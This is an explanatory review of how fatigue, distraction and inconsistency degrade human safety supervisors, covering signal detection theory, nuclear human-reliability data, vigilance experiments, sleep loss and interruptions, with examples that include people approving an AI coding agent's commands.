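# Fatigue, distraction and inconsistency in human safety supervision, and how they grow with task complexity and stress

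## What a safety supervisor does and how the errors are counted

In human safety supervision, a person watches, approves or stops the work of a machine or of other people to catch dangerous events before they do harm. Reactor operators, air traffic controllers, radiologists who check a program's reading of a scan, and programmers who approve an AI agent's commands all do this. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, similarly define oversight as the supervision of a system by one or more people, who usually have the power to change how it runs or what results from it.

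Much of the research on supervisors' errors concerns fatigue, distraction and inconsistency. Fatigue is a decline in attention or judgement that builds up with lost sleep, time on task or the number of decisions made. Researchers call the fall in detections as a watch goes on the vigilance decrement. Distraction is the drift or pull of attention away from the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles who finds the job so dull that their mind wanders. Inconsistency is unwanted variation in judgements of the same case, whether by different people or by one person on different days. Measuring the harm from any of these requires a way to count errors, and the right count depends on the supervisor's job.

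### Watching, approving and taking over

In one simulator exercise, fourteen crews of reactor operators faced the same scenario, which began when a cooling-water pump stopped. The alarm panel had been dark until then, and the assessors had identified nothing that should have made the failure hard to detect, but no procedure told the crews to look for it. One crew missed it. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024), an overview of work at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that the assessors commented on poor practices and too little questioning. When a supervisor's job is to watch for rare events, nothing happens most of the time, and the supervisor has to notice unprompted when something does.

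A programmer who supervises a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, may have a different job. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how its coding agent, Claude Code, long worked by default. The agent asked for approval before running a command or modifying a file, and the user said yes or no. Because the agent asks, the user doesn't have to notice that a decision is needed. The risk is that the user can start answering without really looking, a decline that Anthropic's engineers call approval fatigue.

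Taking over control adds a time limit to the supervisor's task. The safety driver of an automated car has to notice that the car is failing, work out what it is doing and steer before it leaves the lane. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this handover and distinguish it from error detection, in which a person identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. Handover requires situational awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what the system is doing and what surrounds it. A driver with good judgement may still lack this awareness after looking away for ten minutes.

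Real posts often combine these jobs. In Chang's example, the reactor crews began by watching a panel and later had to shut the reactor down after a total loss of cooling to certain pump seals. All of the jobs also require what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, which means the supervisor must be able to affect what happens. A supervisor whose stop button doesn't work will fail however alert they are, and it would be odd to attribute that failure to fatigue.

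### Misses, false alarms and the criterion

A miss lets a dangerous case pass, and a false alarm stops a harmless one. Suppose a coding agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 5 are dangerous, and the reviewer catches 80% of the dangerous actions and stops 5% of the harmless ones. The reviewer then stops 4 dangerous actions, misses 1, and stops about 50 of the 995 harmless actions. Of the roughly 54 actions stopped, about 93% are false alarms.

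This is mostly because dangerous actions are rare. If 50 of the 1,000 actions were dangerous, the same reviewer would catch 40 and raise about 48 false alarms, so only a little over half of the stops would be mistaken. Even a supervisor with good judgement will therefore mostly stop harmless actions when the system is fairly safe.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, describes the reviewer with two numbers. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the reviewer tells dangerous cases from harmless ones. The criterion (c) measures how much evidence of danger the reviewer needs before acting. In the simplest version of the theory, each case gives the reviewer an impression of how dangerous it is. Impressions of harmless cases follow a bell curve, and impressions of dangerous cases follow another of the same width, shifted upward. The distance between the two peaks,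 in standard deviations, is d′. The reviewer stops every case whose impression exceeds some threshold, and c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

Both numbers follow from the hit rate H (the share of dangerous cases stopped) and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For this reviewer, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 2.49 and c is about 0.40. The value of c is positive when a reviewer leans towards letting things through and negative when they lean towards stopping them.

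A reviewer's criterion can shift while their eyesight, knowledge and d′ stay the same, perhaps because they have just been scolded for holding up the work or for missing something.

| Reviewer's leaning | c | Dangerous actions caught (of 5) | Missed | False alarms (of 995) | Share of stops that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to stop | 1.08 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 10 | 78% |
| As in the example | 0.40 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 50 | 93% |
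| Quick to stop | −0.40 | 4.75 | 0.25 | 199 | 98% |

The figures are averages over many batches of 1,000. Moving from the middle row to the bottom one catches 0.75 more dangerous actions per batch but raises about 150 more false alarms, so roughly 200 more harmless actions are stopped for each additional dangerous one. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does, which the theory does not cover. Under the theory, shifting the criterion can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. Reducing both, or one without increasing the other, requires higher sensitivity. With a d′ of 3.17, for instance, the reviewer could still catch 4 of the 5 dangerous actions while raising only 10 false alarms.

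A tired supervisor who catches less may have become worse at telling cases apart or more reluctant to interrupt, and the two problems need different remedies. The supervisor may also have lapsed and not responded at all, which the two-number model does not represent separately. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in the overseer's role, frames its hypotheses in terms of sensitivity and criterion. A long record of the reasoning behind a recommendation might lull the overseer and lower sensitivity (d′). Or it might give the overseer more to verify and shift the criterion towards rejection, which would raise false alarms on correct work without necessarily changing d′.

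### Human error probability

Reactor engineers mostly use a simpler measure, the human error probability of a task, which is the number of errors divided by the number of chances to make them in a given context. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, an NRC staff draft by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, gives examples from maintenance records at German nuclear plants: 1 error in 490 for operating a circuit breaker under normal conditions, 1 in 33 for connecting a cable between a test facility and a control cabinet, and 1 in 7 for transporting fuel assemblies.

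The hard part of calculating an error rate is choosing what to divide by. The reviewer in the worked example makes about 51 errors in 1,000 decisions, an overall error probability of 5%. A reviewer who approved everything unread would make only 5 errors, or 0.5%, and would appear ten times as good despite stopping none of the dangerous actions. Revealing this problem requires separate rates, with misses divided by the 5 dangerous actions and false alarms by the 995 harmless ones.

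Errors in watching are also hard to count, because a quiet shift is not divided into separate cases. Two databases of reactor simulator runs use different units. The NRC's SACADA database scores crews on training objectives, each of which may cover several steps of a procedure, while the Korean HuREX database scores individual steps. Xing and colleagues caution that this difference may affect their reported error rates.

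Small counts also make error probabilities uncertain. One of fourteen crews missed the stopped pump, which gives an error probability of 7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 34%.

Human reliability analysis is the branch of engineering that estimates these probabilities, usually for a probabilistic risk assessment, which models how combinations of equipment failures and human errors could lead to an accident. Xing and colleagues count about fifty methods worldwide. In the NRC's approach, the analyst reconstructs the scenario, identifies the important human actions, breaks each action into critical tasks, and asks how each task could fail. The NRC sorts the possible failures into failures of detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams. The crew that did not notice the pump failed at detection, while a programmer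 who reads and understands a destructive command but approves it anyway has failed at decision-making.

The analyst then adjusts the error probability for performance-influencing factors, which are conditions such as poor visibility, time pressure or task complexity. The NRC lists 20 of them. How to combine several at once is disputed, and is discussed under stress.

For an action with a deadline the method keeps two routes to failure apart. Let P_c be the probability that the crew gets the task wrong although it has enough time, and P_t the probability that the time needed exceeds the time available. The overall error probability is then

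P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

A crew with a 1% chance of a mistake and a 5% chance of running out of time fails about 6% of the time. Better training in diagnosis would do little to lower that rate. Because a supervisor can do everything right and still finish too late, takeover failures need to be counted separately.

### Where the numbers come from

Many older methods rested on thin data. The NRC's answer was to gather error data from wherever it could find them and sort them into a common format, under the name IDHEAS-DATA (the first part stands for Integrated Human Event Analysis System). The collection fills 27 tables, most of them devoted to a single performance-influencing factor, and draws on five kinds of source:

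- Nuclear simulators and plant records, such as the SACADA training data and the German maintenance figures.
- Operational records from other fields. Air traffic control supplies one entry of 800 operational errors in 40 million operations, a rate that looks low partly because controllers and pilots often recover from a slip before it counts.
- Controlled experiments in the research literature. These fix the context, but the participants are usually not licensed professionals, and few experiments repeat the same task often enough to measure a rare error.
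- Expert judgement, in which a panel estimates error probabilities through a formal procedure. One such panel assumed that control-room operators who follow procedures and have the right information will reach the right diagnosis, which may not hold outside a control room.
- Inference from statistics and rankings. A study of aircraft maintenance, for example, traced 16% of human errors to communication. Without knowing how often the technicians communicated successfully, nobody can turn that into an error probability.

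Xing and colleagues write that ideal data would count errors and chances for error in the same context, with repeated measurement, varied personnel and a range of tasks, but that "such ideal data do not exist." The final numbers therefore involve a good deal of judgement. For example, simulator records showed 4 missed alarms in 1,872, or about 2 in 1,000. The staff wanted the error rate under the best possible conditions, so they divided this figure by 5 to 10 to remove other influences that might have been present. After weighing the result with eleven other figures, some of them engineering judgements, they settled on 1 in 10,000 as the lowest error probability for detection. This may well be a fair estimate of human performance at its best, but it is about a twentieth of the rate counted in the simulator.

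The gaps are considerable, as the staff acknowledge, and every table has some. Only a few of the entries on best-case performance cover decision-making, the function that matters most to someone approving an agent's commands. The collection also has no separate treatment of errors of commission, which are wrong actions taken rather than necessary ones omitted. The draft presents data as of 2019 and warns analysts not to use the tables without first checking the entries, which nobody had independently verified. The final version, the NRC's *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), came out in January, and a companion report, the NRC's *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025), followed in July.

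But verification cannot supply missing observations. Chang reports that preliminary comparisons found that simulator data differed too much from other sources, such as maintenance records, for the discrepancies to be neglected. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, note that the final database still draws mainly on conventional reactors, and that harsher conditions tend to have fewer entries. They built an artificial dataset with a similar pattern to see how this affects the estimates. In their three test cases, the top of the plausible range (the 95th percentile) was 1.9 to 3.6 times the bottom (the 5th). Where fewer than three entries supported a condition, the ratio could reach 5 to 10. These are order-of-magnitude results from a simplified model, but they suggest that the estimates are least certain for supervisors under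 severe strain, where they would be most useful.

### Continuous and selective oversight

All of these counts start from a given set of cases, but someone has to decide how many of those cases the supervisor sees. Under continuous oversight, the supervisor is expected to watch everything or approve every action. Under selective oversight, the supervisor reviews only the cases picked by a filter, which may be a fixed rule, a statistical model or a random draw. Claude Code has moved away from continuous oversight. Since August 2026, by default, a classifier has evaluated each action and blocked those that look potentially harmful, instead of the user being asked about every command (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*).

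A filter adds errors of its own, because the supervisor never sees a dangerous case that the filter fails to flag. But it also saves the supervisor's attention, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats as a scarce resource to use strategically. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates the choice with two guards for the same coding agent, one that sends its human reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. If the reviewer stayed as sharp on the last case as on the first, the second guard would give more protection, and its only drawback would be the extra hours of review. How far real reviewers fall short of that depends first on how quickly they tire.

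## Fatigue

People use the word "fatigue" for problems with different causes. A radar operator detects fewer echoes half an hour into a watch than at the start because they have been watching for too long (the vigilance decrement). A nurse reacts slowly at the end of a night without sleep. An insurance reviewer may read the two-hundredth file of the day less carefully than the tenth because they have made too many judgements (usually called decision fatigue).

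Different kinds of fatigue also need different remedies. A break or a change of task restores someone tired from long monitoring, but only sleep fully restores someone who is sleep-deprived. Decision fatigue is the hardest kind to isolate, because a reviewer who skims the 200th file may be tired or may have learned from the first 199 that nearly all files are in order. A clean test would vary the number of earlier decisions while keeping the cases, time of day and stakes the same.

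Boredom and low effort can look like mental fatigue, sleepiness or the vigilance decrement. Boredom is a feeling of wanting to do something else, and it can set in during the first minute, while the person still detects everything. Low effort is a choice about how hard to try, so performance should recover as soon as the stakes rise. A sleepy driver may fail to brake without being bored or careless. The vigilance decrement is harder to separate from boredom and low effort, and much of the theory about it concerns how far it is a matter of effort. Quiet shifts can also cause mental fatigue. Xing and colleagues include long hours of monitoring for rare signals among its causes, since staying alert without stimulation demands sustained attention.

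### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). Mackworth built a laboratory substitute for the radar screen, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* as a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface one step every second. Observers had to report when the pointer jumped a double step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every hundred movements.

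Some observers watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Detections dropped sharply after the first 30 minutes and stayed low. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the initial fall at about 10%, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces three early curves from different laboratories. In one, detections fall from about 85% of signals to about 75%, so misses rise by about two thirds, from 15 to 25 in every hundred signals. In the other two, detections start around 70% and end slightly above 50%.

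Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. Observers recovered fully after the half-hour break. In another condition, waiting for a telephone message during the watch lowered detections overall, but they rose sharply when the message came after an hour and urged observers to try harder. Telling observers that an aircraft on a second display was entering a danger zone, and that they should expect more signals, had no effect. Noyes, in a history of the subject, adds that feedback helped, as did amphetamines in the short term.

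Later studies found that the decline often comes even sooner. According to the National Academies' chapter, the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15. A supervisor who swaps with a colleague every hour may therefore spend half of each turn at the reduced level.

### Why detections fall

Some explanations treat attention as a limited supply that continuous use drains. If so, more demanding watches should produce steeper declines, and rest should reverse them. The first prediction has good support, since detections fall faster when events arrive faster, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. But Sharpe and Tyndall point out in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that a draining supply does not explain why the decline starts so quickly, or why a brief pause or a change of task restores people so fast. Mackworth's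 telephone message is also hard to reconcile with the theory, since it gave the observers no rest.

According to mindlessness theory, vigilance declines because the task demands too little. Repetitive work becomes automatic, the mind wanders (a form of distraction), and the person stops taking in the display. If so, performance should decline most on dull, easy watches and hold up on absorbing ones. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) supports the link in continuous tasks. Yet people also decline on complex tasks that resist automation, and one experiment that the National Academies' chapter describes found the opposite of what the theory predicts. After several hundred practice trials had made a detection task automatic, observers maintained their performance through the whole session, and performance declined only in tasks that still needed deliberate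 control.

An experiment in the collection by Xing and colleagues bears on the same point. In the usual task, observers pressed a button for each rare signal, and their error rate rose from 20% in the first ten minutes to 42% in the last ten of a 50-minute session. A second group pressed for every ordinary event and did not press for a signal, a routine meant to encourage mindlessness. Their error rate rose only from 22% to 26%. The comparison isn't decisive, because an observer in the second group who briefly stopped responding would be credited with detecting any signal that appeared.

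The third group of theories concerns how people allocate effort. In the resource-control account, the total supply of attention stays constant, but people's control over it weakens, so more of it goes to other thoughts. In the opportunity-cost account, people continually compare the task with whatever else they could be doing, and put less effort into it if it yields nothing. Both accounts predict that feedback or higher stakes could flatten the decline without rest. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* tested feedback in an 18-minute task. Sensitivity fell between the first and last blocks in both groups, but the standardised fall was 0.40 with feedback and 1.09 without it, a reduction of well over half.

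Observers may also report fewer signals over time without being fatigued, because they begin by expecting too many and adjust as they learn how rare signals are. Craig's (1978) analysis of 30 published studies, which Klein and Feltmate discuss, found strong support for this adjustment. This is a concern when people supervise a fairly safe system, because the more reliably the system behaves, the more reluctant a rational observer becomes to report trouble.

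Klein and Feltmate doubt that any one explanation will cover every case of the vigilance decrement, and the range of species that show it supports their view. Jumping spiders' correct detections fell from about 57% to 40% over roughly twelve minutes, and caffeine reduced the decline. Opportunity costs and mind-wandering seem unlikely to explain this decline in spiders.

### Sensitivity, criterion or lapses

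Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether watchers lose sensitivity to signals, adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them, or lapse more often. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found lower sensitivity. By the late 1970s most reviewers favoured the stricter criterion as the explanation, and accepted a loss of sensitivity mainly where events came quickly and watchers had to compare each one with a remembered standard.

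See and colleagues (1995) reopened the question with a meta-analysis of 42 studies and 138 experimental conditions. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, by 0.73 standardised units on average. They concluded that real losses of sensitivity were much more common than people had believed.

But observers in most vigilance experiments raise very few false alarms, and this can make a change of criterion look like a loss of sensitivity. Suppose an observer's true d′ stays at 4 while the criterion c moves from 1.0 to 1.5 during the watch. Hits fall from 84% to 69%. The true false-alarm rate also falls, from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 4,300, but if each block of the watch has only 200 ordinary events, the observer will probably raise no false alarms in either block. Because d′ cannot be calculated from a false-alarm rate of zero, the experimenter substitutes a small number, such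 as half a false alarm per block. The measured d′ then drops from 3.8 to 3.3, although the observer's true sensitivity has not changed.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek made this argument in 2016 and ran an experiment to support it. Observers looked for words naming four-legged creatures. One group also saw lures, the names of creatures without four legs, which drew more false alarms. When the researchers compared only targets with lures, the criterion shifted and sensitivity did not fall. Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of the research and theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson, Besner, and Smilek*, replied that the experiment was unsuited to measuring either criterion or sensitivity in a vigilance task. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, accept the problem with false alarms and propose a way around it. In their preferred task, observers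 watch a stream of images that mostly last 800 milliseconds and report the few that last 1,120. Detections fall within three minutes, so an experimenter can reproduce the decline many times in a session. The experimenter can also change instructions or rewards to encourage enough false alarms to measure.

Experimenters can distinguish lapses from changes in criterion or sensitivity by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often observers report it at each strength, which gives an S-shaped psychometric curve. A stricter criterion shifts the curve towards stronger signals, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because an observer who isn't taking anything in misses even the most obvious signal.

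McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared psychometric curves for the first and last blocks of a watch by 99 young adults. They found a stricter response criterion, more lapses and a loss of sensitivity. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, reanalysed data from 553 people on a different task and found the first two changes, but no robust loss of sensitivity. They suggest that McCarley and Yamani's observers lost sensitivity because they had to hold a standard in memory, and that memory became less precise. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, reached a similar result in a preregistered replication. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports the largest test designed to provoke a loss of sensitivity,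 in which 356 people did a fast, visually cluttered task. It found decisive evidence against such a loss.

The recent evidence therefore favours drift in the criterion and lapses of attention as the usual causes. Klein and Feltmate still think it unwarranted to rule out losses of sensitivity in every task. Such losses seem most likely in tasks with fast events and a standard held in memory, and these tasks exist outside the laboratory. The choice of remedy depends on the cause. Feedback, or test signals inserted among the real ones, might correct a criterion that has drifted, but would do little for a supervisor during a lapse, who may miss an obvious danger as easily as a subtle one. A second person or a repeated alarm would help more with lapses.

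### Sleep loss and night work

Sleep researchers measure lapses directly. In the psychomotor vigilance task, which usually lasts ten minutes, a timer starts at irregular moments and the person presses a button to stop it. By convention, a response that takes half a second or more counts as a lapse. The task requires almost no learning and no judgment, so it mainly measures whether the person is ready to respond.

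Van Dongen and colleagues (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, tested 48 healthy adults. Three groups spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks, and a fourth stayed awake for three nights. Lapses in attention increased daily in the four-hour and six-hour groups. By the end, their deficits matched those of people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose far less, so most did not notice how impaired they were. This is a serious problem for any rule that relies on supervisors to report when they are unfit.

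The mental-fatigue table in the collection by Xing and colleagues allows some comparisons. One meta-analysis, drawing on 247 papers, expresses accuracy on complex tasks as a share of rested performance. For work in the body's daytime the share is

1 − 0.004 × (hours awake)

and at night the coefficient is 0.009. After 24 hours awake, accuracy would be about 10% below normal by day and 22% below it at night. The same analysis puts the loss from less than four hours' sleep at 6.7% for each successive day, against 0.8% for milder restriction. Another meta-analysis, of reaction tasks like those of astronauts, yields multipliers for the error rate:

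| Sleep | Error rate relative to adequate rest |
|---|---|
| Well rested | 0.6 |
| Adequate rest | 1.0 |
| Severe loss, short term | 1.7 |
| Moderate loss, long term | 4.0 |
| Severe loss, long term | 8.7 |

In these figures, moderate sleep loss over a long period has a worse effect than severe loss over a short one, which agrees with Van Dongen and colleagues' result. The figures come mostly from simple tasks, and the effect on judgement is less uniform. In one experiment in the table, sleep loss left critical reasoning intact, but after 32 to 36 hours awake the participants played a realistic marketing game worse. They stuck to plans that had stopped working and were slow to grasp that the situation had changed. Sleep-deprived supervisors may likewise be unable to abandon a wrong argument, even when they can still follow one.

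The number of lapses a tired person will have in a shift is fairly predictable, but nobody can say when the next one will happen. A common explanation is that the drive to sleep and the effort to stay awake compete from moment to moment. Hours awake and the body clock, which change slowly, determine how often the drive to sleep is stronger. The exact timing of a lapse depends on small, rapid fluctuations in the brain that no one can observe in advance.

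Suppose a rested supervisor lapses on 2% of signals and one short of sleep on 8%, and that the lapses are independent. Xing and colleagues give the same fourfold increase in error rates as a possible effect of long-term sleep of under five hours. Over 50 signals, the rested supervisor misses one on average and the tired one misses four. The chance of getting through all 50 without a lapse is 36% for the rested supervisor and under 2% for the tired one. A manager can therefore predict that a tired supervisor is likely to miss signals, but not which ones. Adding a second tired supervisor would reduce the chance of missing a signal to 0.64% (8% of 8%) if their lapses were independent, but it helps less if the low point of the body clock makes both lapse more at the same hour.

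*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan et al., 2004) compared interns, who are doctors in their first year of training, on two schedules in random order. The traditional schedule included shifts of 24 hours or more, and the new one eliminated those shifts and cut weekly hours. Interns made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100 on the new one. They made more than five times as many serious diagnostic errors on the traditional schedule as on the new one.

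A larger trial by Landrigan and colleagues, *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (2020), found the opposite. In six children's intensive care units, doctors in training made more serious errors on the schedule without long shifts, 97 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79 on the schedule with them. But they also each looked after more patients, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for that. The long shifts were probably still tiring, but a hospital that shortens shifts without hiring more doctors increases each doctor's workload, which may cause more errors than the reduced fatigue prevents.

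The evidence on night work is thinner for nuclear operators. One study tabulated by Xing and colleagues found correlations of about 0.25 between night shifts and errors of detection and diagnosis during normal operation, and almost none for morning or afternoon shifts. This correlation is weak, and other differences between shifts may contribute to it. Xing and colleagues note that people who work shifts all year adapt better than those who work an occasional night, so experiments on daytime volunteers may exaggerate the problem for professionals. However, they found few studies of operators in a severe accident, where long hours, hard thinking and lost sleep would occur together.

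### Long runs of decisions

Much less is known about decision fatigue. The table has one experiment that comes close to isolating it. Students read about a job candidate, and the facts they read first had more influence on the impressions of those who had just taken a two-hour final exam than on those of less tired students. That suggests a tired reviewer might settle on an early impression and discount what follows, but the experiment gives no error rate. In another entry, experienced technicians taking measurements with analogue instruments made errors 9% of the time in the morning and 35% in the afternoon. With digital instruments, which were less demanding to use, the rates were 5% and 11%. Time of day and hours worked changed together, so the comparison cannot show which caused the increase.

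Checking passports is closer to what an approving supervisor does. In an experiment by Fysh, participants compared 200 pairs of faces, at about five or six seconds a pair, and only 16 of the pairs showed different people. Between the first 50 pairs and the last 50, the share of mismatched pairs they wrongly accepted rose from 34% to 46%, while the share of matched pairs they wrongly rejected fell from 32% to 25%. Xing and colleagues write that errors on mismatched pairs stayed about the same, but their own table contradicts this.

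With a mismatch as the signal, the two rates give a sensitivity (d′) that fell only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.77, and a response criterion (c) that rose from 0.03 to 0.29. Participants were nearly as able as before to tell faces apart, but had become more willing to accept pairs as matches. This shift might occur even without fatigue, because twenty minutes of mostly genuine pairs could teach participants to expect a match. The mismatch rates are also based on very few pairs per person.

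This ambiguity also applies to people who approve an AI agent's actions, and to models that assume these reviewers tire with each request. A break should restore a reviewer's scrutiny if it fell because of fatigue, but not if it fell because nearly every request so far was harmless, since the reviewer will still expect harmless requests after the break.

### From the laboratory to the field

According to Xing and colleagues' summary of the laboratory evidence, detection errors begin to rise after 20 minutes of sustained attention and roughly double by 40 minutes. The experiments behind this summary vary a good deal.

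| Task | Errors at the start | Errors later |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing lines shown together, easy difference | 12% | 13% (20–30 min) |
| Comparing lines shown one after another, easy difference | 13% | 31% (20–30 min) |
| Comparing lines shown one after another, hard difference | 32% | 54% (20–30 min) |
| Hearing three different odd digits in a row, morning | 3% | 16% (45 min) |
| Hearing three different odd digits in a row, afternoon | 8% | 20% (45 min) |

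The increase ranges from almost nothing to a factor of five, so doubling is a rough middle value. Applying it to every kind of supervision would often produce badly wrong estimates.

The largest field test of fatigue took place in breast screening in England, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms. They usually work through a batch in the same order, so if both tire towards the end, the same women get two tired readers. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2016) reports a trial of about 1.2 million women in which the second reader went through half of the batches in reverse. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women with the reversed order and 0.87% with the usual one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

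The readers may have tired without the trial detecting it. Suppose each reader misses 10% of cancers at the start of a batch and 20% at the end, that the rate rises steadily between the two, and that the readers' misses are otherwise independent. If they read the batch in the same order, both will miss the same cancer 2.33% of the time on average. If they read it in opposite orders, this falls to 2.17%. With a little over 5,000 cancers in each half of the trial, reversing one reader's order would catch about nine more, while chance would typically produce a difference of about a hundred between the halves. So even if fatigue had doubled each reader's miss rate, the trial would almost certainly have found no gain. It does rule out a large benefit from changing the order.

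*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2024), a later analysis of the same screening programme, examined fatigue more directly by following 360 readers through their batches. As a batch went on, the readers became faster and raised fewer false alarms, and the share of cancers they detected did not change significantly. This is better evidence that the classic decrement is absent from this job, and there are plausible reasons why. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished, whereas Mackworth's double step was gone in a second. Readers also set their own pace, can pause, and make a decision on every case, so they are never waiting for something to happen. Someone who approves requests one at a time, at their own speed, shares some of these advantages, while a guard watching a bank of cameras has none of them.

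In the air traffic control data that Xing and colleagues present, most operational errors came in the first 30 minutes after a controller took over a position. Their best-case figures include an error probability of 1 in 10,000 for controllers more than 100 minutes into a shift. Controllers who have just taken over have to build up a picture of the traffic, and this may matter more than tiredness. The error count alone cannot establish that, because every turn at a position includes the first 30 minutes but some end within an hour. If the explanation holds, very frequent rotation has a drawback, because each handover starts another period of higher risk.

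In jobs that do consist of waiting, field results look more like laboratory results. Sharpe and Tyndall report that trained lifeguards become worse at detecting drowning within ten minutes of continuous watching, regardless of experience. In a small experiment that Xing and colleagues include, trained students monitored a simulated reactor control room with almost nothing to do until an alarm sounded, then had 30 minutes to complete a procedure. When the alarm sounded after an hour and a half, 8% failed to finish. When it sounded after three and a half hours, 67% failed, as did 83% of those who had been free to read or use the internet. Xing and colleagues identify this sudden move from idleness to high demand as a gap in the data for real plants. A supervisor faces the same change when a system that has run well for hours fails.

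## Distraction

Unlike fatigue, distraction (the drift or pull of attention away from the task) doesn't need time to build up. A well-rested safety driver can lose track of the road in the first minute of a shift and be fully attentive again in the second. Distraction takes four main forms:

- Mind wandering, in which thoughts drift to something unrelated, often without the person noticing.
- A chosen second task, such as answering messages during a quiet watch.
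- An interruption from outside, such as a phone call, which makes the person stop the task and return to it later.
- Inattentional blindness, in which a person looks at the scene but fails to see something unexpected in it, because their attention is on another part or feature.

Even if a company forbids phones and restricts interruptions, people's minds can still wander, and inattentional blindness can affect those who are doing exactly what their employer asked.

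### Mind wandering

Experimenters often study mind wandering by stopping people at unpredictable moments and asking where their attention was. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (2025) used this method with 310 undergraduates. The students watched a stream of digits for ten minutes and pressed the space bar for every digit except 3, which made up about one in twenty. The stream stopped fifteen times, and each time the students rated their attention from 1 (completely on task) to 5 (completely off task).

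From the first third of the task to the last, the average rating rose from about 1.4 to 1.8. An index of how accurately the students told 3s from other digits fell by about 7%, and their reaction times became more uneven. Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.48 between the two trends. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* found the same link over 20 minutes in military personnel.

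The correlation doesn't establish that mind wandering caused the errors. Some students may have stopped trying, which would affect both their thoughts and their accuracy. Each third of the task contained only five 3s, so any one student's accuracy score is rough. Students who rated themselves more motivated had a smaller rise in mind wandering, but the study didn't find that their accuracy fell any less. That is some reason to doubt that motivation alone can keep a supervisor accurate. However, the students rated their motivation after the task, so the ratings may partly reflect how well they thought they had done.

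### Interruptions and second tasks

Interruptions and second tasks are easier to study, because an experimenter can impose them. Xing and colleagues sorted the results of such experiments into three groups. They call the mildest group distraction, a term they use more narrowly than it is used here. In this group, a person gives some spare attention to another activity while continuing the main task. In an interruption, the person stops the main task, does something else and then resumes. In concurrent multitasking, the person handles two or more tasks at once or switches quickly between them. The last column below applies their multipliers to a task that people normally get wrong once in 1,000 attempts.

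| Competing demand | Error rate relative to normal | A rate of 1 in 1,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction (narrow sense) | 0.8 to 2 times | 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 500 |
| Interruption | 2 to 10 times | 1 in 500 to 1 in 100 |
| Concurrent multitasking | 10 to 40 times | 1 in 100 to 1 in 25 |

The first range starts below 1 because an undemanding distraction sometimes helps a person stay alert. The boundaries between the groups matter because researchers have described talking on the phone while driving both as distraction and as multitasking, and the multipliers for the two differ by a factor of at least five.

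The effect also depends on the main task. A concurrent task can multiply errors by 20 when people listen for changes in sounds, but by 5 to 10 when they watch for visual changes. People who have to diagnose several problems at once can make up to 37 times as many errors.

Interruptions do the most harm to tasks with a fixed order of steps, because the person has to remember where they stopped. The table's figures are for detecting signals and carrying out actions. Errors of understanding rise by a factor of only 1.2 to 3, and decisions may even improve. Xing and colleagues include a study by Nicholas and Cohen, which found that people put more effort into collecting information and considering alternatives after an interruption. A phone call halfway through a shutdown procedure is therefore probably more dangerous than one between two approval requests.

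Most of these multipliers come from controlled experiments. Xing and colleagues note that licensed professionals have ways of managing competing demands that studies usually don't document. The multipliers also can't apply to every task, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. A fortyfold increase is possible only where people normally err no more than 2.5% of the time.

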